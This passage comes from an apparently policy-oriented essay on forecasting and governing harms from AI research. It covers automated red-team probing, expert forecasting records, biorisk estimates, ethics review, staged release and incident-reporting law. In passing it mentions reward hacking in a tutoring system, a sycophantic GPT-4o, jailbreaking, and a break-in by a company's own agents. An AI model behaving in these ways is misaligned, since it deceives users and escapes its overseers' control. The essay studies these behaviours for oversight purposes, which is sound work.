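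In at least one exception to the rule, researchers used a theory to predict new behaviours before observing them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how Varma and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between two mechanisms, one for memorising and one for generalising. From this explanation they predicted, and then confirmed, that a network that has learned the general rule can lose it again after further training on fewer examples, and that a network can generalise late and only partly. Making such predictions for large models would require a comparably good theory of how those models work, and the networks in these experiments were tiny.

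Forecasts of general ability are a weaker exception. Berti and colleagues describe research that uses performance on simpler tasks to predict performance on harder ones, and Ruan and colleagues found that one combined score explains most of the differences between models. A developer could therefore expect the next model to be better at many things, including some that nobody has tested. This is a good reason to test more widely, but the developer still wouldn't know what to look for.

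### Can automated probing find what nobody has named?

One response is to use another model to search for such behaviour. That model has to produce many different situations and detect when the model under test does something worrying.

Models are already good at producing test situations. Jones and colleagues had one write 100,000 queries from a single instruction, more than a human team could realistically write, and had it invent assistants with different jobs and personalities. The researchers' forecasts can also help decide how to spend money on the search. They used them to predict whether, on a fixed budget, a cheap model writing many attacks or an expensive one writing fewer would find a more dangerous query. The forecasts were right 63 per cent of the time, only slightly better than the 54 per cent achieved by always choosing the option that won more often. When the choice made more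 than a hundredfold difference, they were right 79 per cent of the time.

Recognising trouble is harder. If the researchers give the probe a precise target, they again have to name the behaviour first. Jones and colleagues add that searching directly for a behaviour can mislead, either by turning up examples so rare that no user would ever meet them or by missing common ones because the researchers looked in the wrong place.

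A broad target works better for this purpose. Betley and colleagues used a second model as a judge, and it could rate praise for Nazis or the enslavement of humans as harmful without their having listed such answers in advance. Researchers can therefore probe for a broad class of bad conduct without specifying the form it will take.

A broad target also produces false alarms. In the experiment with odd but harmless tastes, the false-alarm rate was about 5 per cent. If a probe examined 100,000 conversations and wrongly flagged that share, people would have to read through 5,000 false reports to find the few that mattered. They could give that job to a model, but METR found that AI agents were often unreliable at reading the records of the Hugging Face attack, even though people already knew that an attack had taken place.

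Harmful behaviour is even harder to detect when it looks good. A judge model trained on people's approval might have rated the flattering version of GPT-4o as highly as its first users did, and a test that recorded only clear violations would have missed the expert testers' vague unease.

These experiments don't show what share of unnamed behaviours a probe would find. To measure that, developers could run a probe before release, keep a dated record of everything it flagged, and compare the record with what users later encountered. Once a probe has found even one example, the other methods become more useful, because researchers can write similar queries, estimate how often the behaviour will occur among millions of users, and check whether it grows with model size.

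Developers can continue forecasting after release. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries, as a sign of how close a model is to doing something its makers don't want. This reduces the need to guess what people will ask, and their forecasts' weakest assumption was about what those queries would be. But the tracking happens months after researchers write their impact statement, and only the company that runs the model can see the queries.

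## What would a forecast add to an impact statement?

A forecast would add an estimate of how likely a harm is and when to expect it, which impact statements almost always leave out. Tests on smaller models can help predict what a system will do, but not whether a company will release it or whether criminals will take an interest in it. To predict those things, authors have to rely on human judgement, and people have a mixed record of forecasting AI.

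### How well people have forecast AI

Most of the evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which repeatedly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry. It asks the same questions of members of the public and of superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. A total of 264 experts and superforecasters answered both the first survey, in summer 2025, and the eighth, in spring 2026.

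*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a programming test that includes a set of hard problems. In a survey held in November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 per cent of these problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030 (Forecasting Research Institute, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, 2026). Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on them.

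The forecast was too low, but the error looks larger in percentages than in the number of problems. A reader of the report pointed out that the test set contained only 15 problems, so the experts had expected about two correct solutions and GPT-5.2 produced five. A model with a 14 per cent chance of solving each problem would get five or more right about one time in 20. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for any one model's score, but it is somewhat more likely for a record, because a record is the best result among many models.

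In the spring of 2026, panel members forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed. Most of the increase the panel expected over eight months appeared in METR's figures within three weeks.

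These misses continue an older pattern. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to AI developments that later occurred.

| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
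|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score it reached on MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score it reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of biological risk covers harms closer to those an impact statement might discuss. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected this after 2030. The Institute then tested OpenAI's o3 with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the model had reached that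 level by April 2025. Most of the forecasts were therefore wrong by at least five years, even though the question was in the experts' own field.

Other forecasts were too high. A non-profit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus. One group could use only the internet, while another could also use language models, some with their biological safeguards removed. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports 77 forecasters' predictions of the results. The median forecaster expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the language-model group to complete all three core tasks. The true figures were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent, or about five people and four if the groups were of equal size. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit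 from language models, and it used models from the summer of 2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones. But it does show that people who had underestimated AI's test scores could overestimate its practical effects.

In a parallel from another field, forecasters in the 2022 tournament overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. The median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million tonnes and the median expert 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be cheaper than it was. Perhaps people tend to underestimate progress on tests and overestimate how fast things change outside them. A handful of questions can't establish that pattern, but if it holds, authors who correct for one error should be careful not to add to the other.

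It also isn't clear whom an author should ask. Experts did better than superforecasters on the tournament's AI questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. In the laboratory trial, superforecasters came closest and virologists did worst, with a median forecast of 40 per cent for the group with language models. Combining forecasts helped more than choosing the right profession. The tournament's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. Individuals did no better than assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. An author working alone should probably start from a trend line or a group's existing forecast.

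### From a capability to a harm

An author who estimates the chance that a model will lead to an epidemic has to allow for release, access, intent, safeguards and response, as well as the ability that a virology test measures. Suppose a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Its makers might keep it private. If they released it, someone who wanted to start an epidemic would still have to gain access, get past the model's refusals, buy the materials and succeed in the laboratory. Health authorities might then contain the outbreak.

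Forecasters in the 2025 study tried to do this. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched the best team of virologists. The estimate was 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. In that scenario, it fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaking (tricks that get round a model's refusals) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. On these estimates, the two safeguards together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

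Later estimates suggest that such forecasts may be inconsistent with one another. AI had already matched the virologists by the time the Institute surveyed the 77 forecasters for the laboratory trial, yet their median estimate for a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3 per cent, not 1.5. These were different people, and the definition of an outbreak had changed slightly, so they may not have contradicted themselves. They may also have doubted that a test of knowledge reveals much about laboratory skill, and the trial's results gave some support to that doubt. After learning those results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged.

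*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models how test results translate into harm, using historical cases, expert opinion and the frequency of similar events. In one scenario, AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and a study of the practical steps of an attack also finds a significant effect. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. The report equates this rise with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average epidemic of roughly two million deaths. Reviewers reached similar middle estimates, but all the forecasts were highly uncertain.

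A simpler calculation, with invented numbers, shows how the steps combine. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that the next model has a dangerous ability, a 0.6 chance that its makers release it if it does, and a 0.1 chance that serious misuse follows if both happen. The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.03, or 3 per cent.

| If the author changes | Calculation | Chance of serious misuse |
|---|---|---|
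| Nothing | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 | 0.03 |
| The ability to a certainty | 1 × 0.6 × 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Release to 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.045 |
| Misuse to 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Misuse to 0.01 | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.01 | 0.003 |
| All three to half as much again | 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.15 | 0.10 |

An error in one factor changes the final figure in the same proportion, so a tenfold overestimate of misuse makes the figure ten times too high. Moderate errors in the same direction also compound quickly, as in the last row. The chance of misuse deserves the most attention because its estimate could be furthest off. An estimate of 0.5 for the ability can be too low by a factor of two at most, but an estimate of 0.1 for misuse could be too low by a factor of ten or too high by a factor of a hundred. Machine learning researchers probably also know least about this factor.

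The factors also have to be conditional. Makers who discover a dangerous ability may become less willing to release the model, so multiplying by the usual rate of release would overstate the risk. The product also covers only one route to harm. Multiplying by the chance of release would have left out the risk of the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, which needed neither a public release nor a person who intended an attack.

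Writing out the factors has some use even when the final number is poor. Readers can replace a factor they disagree with and update the result as events unfold, which they couldn't do with a single figure of 3 per cent. In the example, the estimate rises from 0.03 to 0.06 if the ability appears, and to 0.1 if the makers then release the model.

### A vague sentence rewritten as a forecast

Among the NeurIPS statements that Boyarskaya and colleagues quote, one by Sharma and Kaul warns that the work could "adversely impact people employed via crowd-sourcing sites" to review and label data. Boyarskaya and colleagues list it as an encouraging example, and it does identify the people at risk, which many authors failed to do. But a reader can't tell whether to expect the harm next year or ever. An invented rewriting might be:

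*If we publish our code by the end of 2020, there is a 20 per cent chance that, by the end of 2023, a company running a crowd-sourcing site will announce a cut in paid labelling because software now does the work. We will count only announcements in the company's own reports or press releases.*

This version has a condition (publication of the code), a probability, a date and a resolution criterion (the observable fact that decides whether the forecast came true). It also describes how the harm would come about. If the authors never publish the code, nobody scores the forecast.

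The criterion is an imperfect stand-in for the harm. Workers could lose most of their income without any company announcing it, or a company could blame software for a cut it had planned anyway. The authors could count paid tasks instead, but only if the sites published the figure. Even then, a fall in the number would not show that this paper had caused it, so most authors would do better to forecast the effects of a type of method than those of a single paper.

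Small details of wording can decide whether a forecast counts as correct. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that this did not count because the models had already been released, though a reader who cared about government control of AI might reasonably say that the predicted event had happened.

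Even specialists can misreport a forecast if its wording is complicated. A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, objected to the claim that forecasters gave slow progress a 28 per cent chance. The forecasters had been asked which of several scenarios would best match reality, and a scenario can be the best match without coming true in every detail. The Institute agreed to correct the report.

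The condition in a conditional forecast needs as much care as the resolution criterion. The panel forecast the FBI's annual total for the money Americans report losing to cybercrime, which was nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $31 billion in 2026 if AI progressed rapidly up to 2030 and $25 billion if it progressed slowly. The FBI's figure makes a good resolution criterion, but nobody can know which of the two forecasts to score until 2030, when the pace of progress becomes clear.

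Once a forecast resolves, its Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so a lower score is better.

| Stated probability | Score if the event occurs | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

If the crowd-sourcing company makes its announcement, the forecast of 0.2 scores 0.64 and a rival forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09, which is much better. A flat denial can also be scored, unlike a claim that something "could" happen. Boyarskaya and colleagues quote a paper in which Wang and others accept that their method may fail in extreme circumstances but state that "it will not bring about any negative ethical or societal consequences". Read literally, this is a probability of 0, and a single counterexample would give it the worst possible score.

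Authors can also expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. If they believe the chance is 0.2, they can expect a score of 0.16 if they write 0.2 and 0.41 if they write 0.7, where lower is better.

### Drawbacks of asking for numbers

A percentage can make an author seem to know more than they do. The 77 forecasters' median estimate for a large outbreak was 0.3 per cent, but a quarter of them gave 0.005 per cent or less and a quarter gave 1 per cent or more, a 200-fold difference. A statement that quoted only the median would hide this disagreement, so authors should give a range and say where it came from. Forecasters who agree can still be wrong. The estimates moved closer together after the forecasters had seen the trial's results and one another's answers, and some of them may have just followed the group.

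Good forecasts also take work. The Institute's studies of biological risk each involved dozens of specialists, whereas most authors who answered Abuhamad and Rheault's survey spent less than two hours on their whole statement. In that time, an author could still write one forecast with a clear criterion, but could do little research on how often similar events happen. Thousands of hurried forecasts might be worse than none if readers took them seriously.

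Authors who are tempted to hide risks from reviewers will also be tempted to understate the probability of harm. The scoring rule does little to deter them, because the score arrives years after publication and the penalty is small. Authors who think the chance of harm is 0.2 but write 0 can expect a score of 0.20, instead of the 0.16 they would expect if they wrote 0.2. If they think the chance is 0.03, the expected penalty for writing 0 is less than 0.001. They could also choose a criterion for harm so strict that hardly any event would meet it, and then give an honest probability of nearly zero.

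Such small penalties also make it hard to learn who is good at forecasting rare harms. If a harm doesn't occur, forecasts of 3 per cent and 0.3 per cent both receive almost no penalty, although they differ tenfold. One could compare the stated probabilities with how often the events happened, but this takes many forecasts. If five events followed 100 forecasts of 3 per cent, the true rate might easily be 3 per cent or 6. It also takes time. About three years after the 2022 tournament, only 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Institute also found no clear link between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about long-term risks, so a good record on near-term questions does little to show whose warnings of catastrophe to believe.

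Publishing a forecast can also change what happens. If a conference paper gives voice cloning a high chance of enabling bank fraud, banks may heed it and stop accepting voices as proof of identity, which would make the prediction fail. Authors can partly allow for this by making two forecasts, one assuming banks act and one assuming they don't, as the experts on biological risk did for worlds with and without safeguards. At most one of the two can be scored, but the difference between them would show a bank how much the authors think acting would reduce the risk.

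These problems are less serious for common harms that somebody already counts, such as fraud, than for rare or gradual ones. Authors could reasonably give numbers for the common harms and, for the rare or gradual ones, name an event that would make them more worried, as the GPT-3 team did with reliability.

### Citing other people's work instead of guessing

Authors might also avoid inventing their own predictions. In *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024), Jessica Hullman, who worked on two of the studies of NeurIPS statements, proposes that authors discuss impacts in the related-work section. They would cite critical scholarship there instead of writing a "free-form brainstorm", and add their own thoughts only where existing work leaves a gap.

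Her reasons concern several weaknesses of the current statements. Critics have less reason to hold back than authors, who have little incentive to criticise their own work. Authors also know what to expect if they fail to cite a relevant paper, whereas they don't know how reviewers use an impact statement. Machine learning researchers have all learned to search the literature, though few have trained in social questions. Authors tend to write about related work early, so a few might discover a problem in time to change the project, though Hullman doubts this would happen often.

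Hullman also reports that Priyanka Nanayakkara, who led those studies, countered that the requirement is based on the assumption that authors are uniquely placed to comment on harms before anyone uses their work. Hullman accepts that authors know the details best, but thinks it is contradictory to say both that seeing consequences takes careful thought and that people new to the subject will describe them well.

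Readers of the blog where Hullman published the idea raised other objections. One predicted that authors would search for any critical paper just before the deadline and all copy the same few citations. The reader said this already happens, with weak papers from about 2020 cited instead of better recent ones, and considered it worse than empty text, which only wastes time. The same reader asked for evidence that impact statements have any effect and suggested exempting a random half of NeurIPS papers to find out. Hullman replied that she did not advocate the statements but expected them to stay, and that researchers could test whether her version was easier to write and gave better results.

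Copied citations are a danger, but reviewers could check them more easily than copied sentences, because they can see whether the cited work concerns the same kind of system. The proposal would also make forecasting easier, since authors could cite a group's estimate of likelihood and explain why their own method raises or lowers it, rather than estimate from nothing. It would not help with a harm that no scholar has discussed.

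### Language models as aids for listing harms

A search for critical work takes time, and several groups have built software to speed up this kind of exploration. Most of it uses language models:

- **AHA!** starts from a description of how someone plans to use an AI system. Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *AHA!*, designed it to combine the people involved with common kinds of misbehaviour and to write examples of how each group might suffer.
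- **BLIP** collects undesirable consequences of digital technologies from online articles, then summarises and sorts them. According to *RiskLens* (2026), researchers can use it to find consequences beyond those they already know.
- **Farsight** works while a developer is writing instructions for an AI application. It finds reports of similar past incidents and suggests uses, people affected and harms, which the developer can edit.

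BLIP and Farsight show authors past events, which should help with foreseeable harms they hadn't read about. AHA! instead addresses the habit of thinking only of a system's users.

*Farsight* (2024) describes a test in which 42 participants listed 895 different harms, some their own and some chosen from the software's suggestions. For each harm, three raters scored on a four-point scale how far they agreed that it was likely and that it was severe. In a typical example, a program that summarises or rewrites email might leak text from other people's messages. The raters scored its likelihood 3, 1 and 2, so they disagreed about whether it was likely. They were given no definition of "likely" and no period in which the harm would have to occur, so no later event could show which of them was right.

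Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, examined which harms language models describe and which they leave out. They collected 91,930 news articles about AI, published between January 2020 and June 2023 by 266 outlets in 30 countries. About 19 per cent mentioned a negative impact. A language model summarised each of these articles as a neutral description of the technology and a list of the harms mentioned. They then trained two models, GPT-3 and the much smaller Mistral-7B, to produce a harm from a description, and compared them with GPT-4 and a version of Mistral-7B that were given only an instruction, without this training.

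Each model had to name one harm for each of 514 descriptions. The researchers rated 99 per cent of GPT-4's harms very plausible, compared with 96 per cent for the trained Mistral-7B. But only 21 per cent of GPT-4's harms and 17 per cent of Mistral-7B's had enough detail. One of GPT-3's answers, for example, was that using AI to manipulate voters could reduce trust in politics, with no explanation of how the manipulation would work. The NeurIPS statements had the same fault. Some of the trained models' answers were not harms at all (9 per cent of Mistral-7B's and 15 per cent of GPT-3's), a mistake GPT-4 did not make.

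To find out what the models missed, Allaham and Diakopoulos sorted the harms into ten categories and compared each category's share with its share in the news.

| Category | News | GPT-4 | Trained Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects on society, such as disinformation and bias | 42% | 27% | 42% |
| Economic effects | 10% | 25% | 14% |
| Privacy | 17% | 24% | 10% |
| Governance of AI | 7% | 0.8% | 6% |
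| Difficulty of detecting AI-generated content | 1.9% | 0 | 0.9% |
| Safety of self-driving cars, drones and similar machines | 1.2% | 0 | 3% |

GPT-4 wrote about jobs and privacy far more often than journalists did. An author who relied on it would get sensible but mostly familiar warnings. The gaps at the bottom of the table are less alarming than they look, because each model could give only one answer per description and would tend to choose the most obvious. Of the 514 harms from the news, ten concerned detecting generated content and six concerned machine safety, so a few more answers might have closed both gaps. "Governance" is also an odd category, since it covers complaints about missing rules as well as harm to anyone.

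The comparison doesn't measure foresight, because the trained models learned from articles of the same period as those in the test. Even a model that matched the news perfectly would only meet Hecht and colleagues' threshold of significant media coverage. A fairer test would use a model whose training text ended before a technology came into use, and compare the model's list with what happened.

Such software mainly helps authors identify types of harm, which is the part they already do best. They could also ask a language model for the probability that a harm will occur by a given date. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of recent comparisons, finds that automated forecasters do better than the general public but worse than the best human forecasters. On ForecastBench, a public ranking, language models had pushed the median member of the public from second place to 22nd within a year by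 October 2025. An author with no forecasting experience might therefore get a better estimate from a model than from intuition, provided the author first writes a question precise enough to have an answer.

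## What can be done about harms no author can name in advance?

Even with better lists and forecasts, authors and their advisers will miss some harms. Somebody has to discover those harms later, and somebody has to act on the discovery. The second step often fails, even when a reviewer has told the authors plainly what is wrong.

### What authors do after an ethics flag

Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, followed papers from one submission to the next to find out whether ethics flags change research. They used ICLR because it is the only one of the three big machine learning conferences that publishes every submission with its reviews. ICLR reviewers flagged 2,498 submissions between 2022 and 2026. Of these, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn, and the researchers found a later public version of 446. They then checked what the authors had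 done about the reviewer's concern.

| What the authors changed | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as the discussion of harms or limitations | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

In the last group, authors added safety tests, sought consent, removed details that identified people or restricted access to their data, among other changes.

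The 17 per cent figure could be too low, because the study misses authors who dropped a project after it was flagged, which would be the strongest effect. It could also be too high, since some authors may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons.

Some flags were probably mistaken too, and an author who ignores a mistaken flag does no harm. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports how specialists judged the papers that ordinary reviewers had flagged that year. Its figures imply that neither specialist saw an ethical issue in about 35 per cent of the papers with two ethics reviews. If the same share of the ICLR flags were mistaken, and authors changed their research only in response to valid flags, they would still have done so in only about a quarter of the validly flagged cases.

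Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left them out of the next version. In most cases, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. The researchers invited all 25 authors to an interview, and three agreed. One called peer review "really about an editorial process", and another compared it to tossing a coin. Three interviews are too few to represent the field, though the answers fit the pattern in the papers.

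Authors comply much more readily when acceptance depends on a particular change. In 2020, NeurIPS had a pool of 22 ethics reviewers examine 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews. According to the chairs' account, reproduced in Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021), they rejected four and conditionally accepted seven. Some authors had to discuss risks more clearly in their impact statement, and others had to make changes such as removing a problematic dataset. The blog's author could not tell what criteria had led to the four rejections, and warned of a fine line between enforcing professional ethics and rejecting papers because people dislike their research questions.

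The next year NeurIPS accepted eight papers subject to ethical conditions, and all eight eventually passed. At a 2021 conference on language research, six of seven such papers passed, as Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky (2021) report in *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021*. But organisers imposed conditions on only a small share of the flagged papers, which numbered about 150 at the language conference and 265 at NeurIPS. Conditions also come late. NeurIPS rejected one paper in 2021 because the chairs thought its authors could not make the necessary changes before the final deadline.

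### Review before funding

Stanford University asks about harms before the research begins. Its Ethics and Society Review, which Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe in *ESR*, covers applications for grants from the university's AI institute. It works as follows:

1. Applicants describe the main risks to society, usually in about a page for a small grant, and say what they will do in their own project to reduce them.
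2. The institute chooses the proposals it wants to fund on their merits.
3. At least two academics read each of these, one from the applicants' broad field and one with a different perspective.
4. The panel either approves the proposal or asks the applicants to respond to its concerns. The institute releases the money only when the process is complete, though it keeps the final decision.

One team planned a tutoring program that would learn to keep students engaged over the long term. The panel pointed out that the program might do best by concentrating on students who were likely to stay anyway and neglecting those most likely to drop out, who are often poorer. The panel identified this form of reward hacking before anyone had built the system. The team promised to work with experts in educational equity throughout the project.

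The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported them all. For 26 of the 35 small projects, panel members raised an ethical issue that the applicants had not mentioned. This is good evidence that authors working alone miss problems that informed colleagues can see.

There is less evidence that the review improved the research. In a survey, 58 per cent of respondents said it had influenced their project's design. Researchers from 15 projects then gave interviews, and four of them could name a concrete change. One group made privacy its main research question. Bernstein and colleagues had no record of what applicants thought or planned beforehand. Also, 12 of the 35 lead researchers did not answer the survey, and a few interviewees had applied partly because they liked the idea of the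 review. Nobody has shown that the projects went on to cause less harm.

Some applicants named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the organisers began to require a plan for reducing it. Funders who ask applicants for probabilities should expect them to be tempted to argue that risks are unlikely, too.

The Collingridge dilemma is a harder objection, because a panel that meets before the work starts knows very little about what the researchers will make. Six interviewees were at such an early stage that they could only say they expected the review to influence them. Companies also fund much of their own research, so a review tied to grants would miss it. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could attach a review to something else its researchers want, such as permission to hire. Nishi and colleagues propose that conferences require an ethics submission before the full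 paper, which would also cover company research.

The Stanford scheme has at least lasted. Its organisers had five years of experience running it by the time of Stanford HAI's *Response to NSF’s Request for Information on Research Ethics* (2024).

### Carrying a flag to the next conference

When a conference rejects a paper, its reviewers lose their influence over the authors, and the next conference's reviewers may not notice the same problem. Bengio and colleagues report that two separate committees reviewed 882 of the papers at NeurIPS 2021. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but they agreed on only three. If one committee flagged a paper, the other had about a 13 per cent chance of flagging it too, though this estimate rests on small numbers.

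Nishi and colleagues therefore want authors who resubmit a paper elsewhere to tell the next conference, in confidence, what kind of ethics flag it received and whether they changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer could then examine the issue without seeing the earlier review or scores. This would keep concerns from being lost when papers move between conferences.

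Low agreement between committees is also the main objection. If many flags are mistaken, authors will have to defend themselves repeatedly against one person's mistake. A fresh reviewer reduces this danger, but the authors still have more work than competitors who were luckier with their reviewers.

Enforcement would also be difficult. Anyone can look up an old flag at ICLR, but NeurIPS does not publicly label the papers its reviewers flag. Chen and Hyland (2025), who led the NeurIPS ethics review committee, explain that authors may choose whether to publish the ethics reviews of their accepted papers. Another conference would have to trust the authors or ask the NeurIPS organisers for confidential records.

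A simple search can catch some problems that reviewers miss. Late in the 2021 review process, the NeurIPS chairs searched all the submissions for the names of datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons, and for work on surveillance and on generating faces or voices. They found papers that reviewers should have flagged but hadn't. However, a search helps only with concerns that somebody has already named.

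### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also release a new model to a few people first and watch what happens before deciding whether to release it more widely. This can reveal a harm that nobody predicted while few people are exposed to it.

Suppose again that a model does something harmful once in every million queries. If the first group of users sends 100,000 queries, the behaviour has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing. If a second group sends 10 million, it will appear about ten times. A developer who notices and fixes the fault then avoids most of the thousand or so cases that would occur in a billion queries from the public. Staged release therefore depends on a large enough middle stage and on somebody checking what the model does there.

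The best-known early example is OpenAI's GPT-2. The company announced the model in February 2019 but released only a small version, followed by larger ones, ending with the largest that November. Partnership on AI counts this among the field's first trials of responsible publication. The GPT-3 team later found no successful misuse of GPT-2, but this doesn't show that the delays prevented any, because misuse might have been just as rare if OpenAI had released the whole model at once.

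OpenAI staged the release by model size rather than by number of users. If an ability appears only in larger models, people who try the small version can't discover it. A developer can avoid this problem by giving a small group access to the full model, but must keep the model on its own servers to be able to withdraw it.

Early users may also be a poor guide to later ones, as OpenAI found with the flattering version of GPT-4o. Harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot, may not appear in a trial of a few weeks. A company whose rivals are about to release similar models also has a reason to keep the trial short. Staged release would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face either, because it happened during testing.

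### Changing a statement after publication

Partnership on AI's advice to revise an assessment as the research develops could extend beyond publication. Authors would add dated notes as they learned more, but leave the original statement in place so that they couldn't delete predictions that turned out badly. For example, the makers of the system that looked up passages in Wikipedia could have added a warning when researchers showed that malicious web pages can manipulate such systems. Anyone who later chose the method would then have seen the warning.

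Publishers have attached ethical notes to papers before, though editors wrote them rather than authors. Prunkl and colleagues describe two cases. In 2015 the computer networking conference SIGCOMM published a study of internet censorship whose authors had collected data through thousands of people's browsers without their knowledge. The organisers put a statement at the top of the paper saying it was ethically controversial. The journal *PNAS* added an expression of concern to a study of how emotions spread on social networks, after pressure from other researchers. Both notes were about how researchers had treated people. They show that a publisher can add a warning, but not that authors would keep one up to date for years.

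Most authors would have little reason to update their impact statements. They move on to other projects, and an added warning might embarrass them or their employer. NeurIPS could reduce the work by asking for an update only when a method becomes widely used. The conference now officially includes studies that test whether earlier results hold up (NeurIPS 2026), and it could invite other researchers to study old impact statements in the same way. Their studies would probably be more candid than the authors' own updates, and would begin to supply the missing comparison of authors' predictions with what happened.

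### Reporting incidents after release

An unpredicted harm may first come to light when it injures somebody. The law can require the company responsible to report it, so that others find out before the same thing happens elsewhere. Mengesha and colleagues describe the duties that legislators had passed by May 2026:

| Law | Who must report | What they must report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "high-risk" systems | Companies that provide or deploy them | Serious incidents, to national authorities |
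| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Companies that provide them | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of leading developers | Catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of leading developers | Catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control |

No other jurisdiction had such a duty at the time. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that a July amendment has since postponed the European duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. This probably delays incident reports about these systems as well.

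These laws cover harms that nobody predicted, but only those that meet their definitions. Mengesha and colleagues complain that the European definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. The two American laws are narrower. The flattery in GPT-4o, for instance, would probably not have qualified as a catastrophe, although a break-in by a company's own agents might count as a loss of control. None of the laws requires the authorities to publish the reports, so a researcher writing an impact statement may never see them.

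Once a new kind of harm has come to light, someone needs to find out whether it is getting worse. Mengesha and colleagues propose a fixed form of question: how often does a particular harm occur in a given period among a given group of people or conversations exposed to a system? Analysts then estimate trends in the amount of use and in the harm per use. If both are rising, the problem is escalating and needs urgent attention. If use is rising but each use is becoming safer, existing safeguards may be working. If the evidence is too poor for even a rough estimate, analysts should decline to give one. An impact statement could include such a question, but only about a harm that somebody has already named.

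Reports are useful only if someone can respond in time. Kolt and colleagues base their case for early action partly on how harm grows when a fault spreads through connected systems. If the number of companies affected by a faulty model doubles every week, a regulator who waits five weeks will face 32 times as many cases. The burden of acting early, for example by requiring extra safeguards after worrying interim tests, often grows much more slowly.

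The usual objection to such caution is that it sacrifices a technology's benefits to prevent harms that may never come. Kolt and colleagues answer that regulators should judge how quickly a harm could spread and how closely the AI system connects to others, so an isolated program would face less intervention than one that runs a water supply. This is a sensible way to act on an unnamed harm, because a regulator can count a system's connections without knowing what will go wrong. Kolt and colleagues leave the question of how much risk should justify intervention to future work.

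### Who would do the work

The remedies deal with different failures, and they put the burden on different people.

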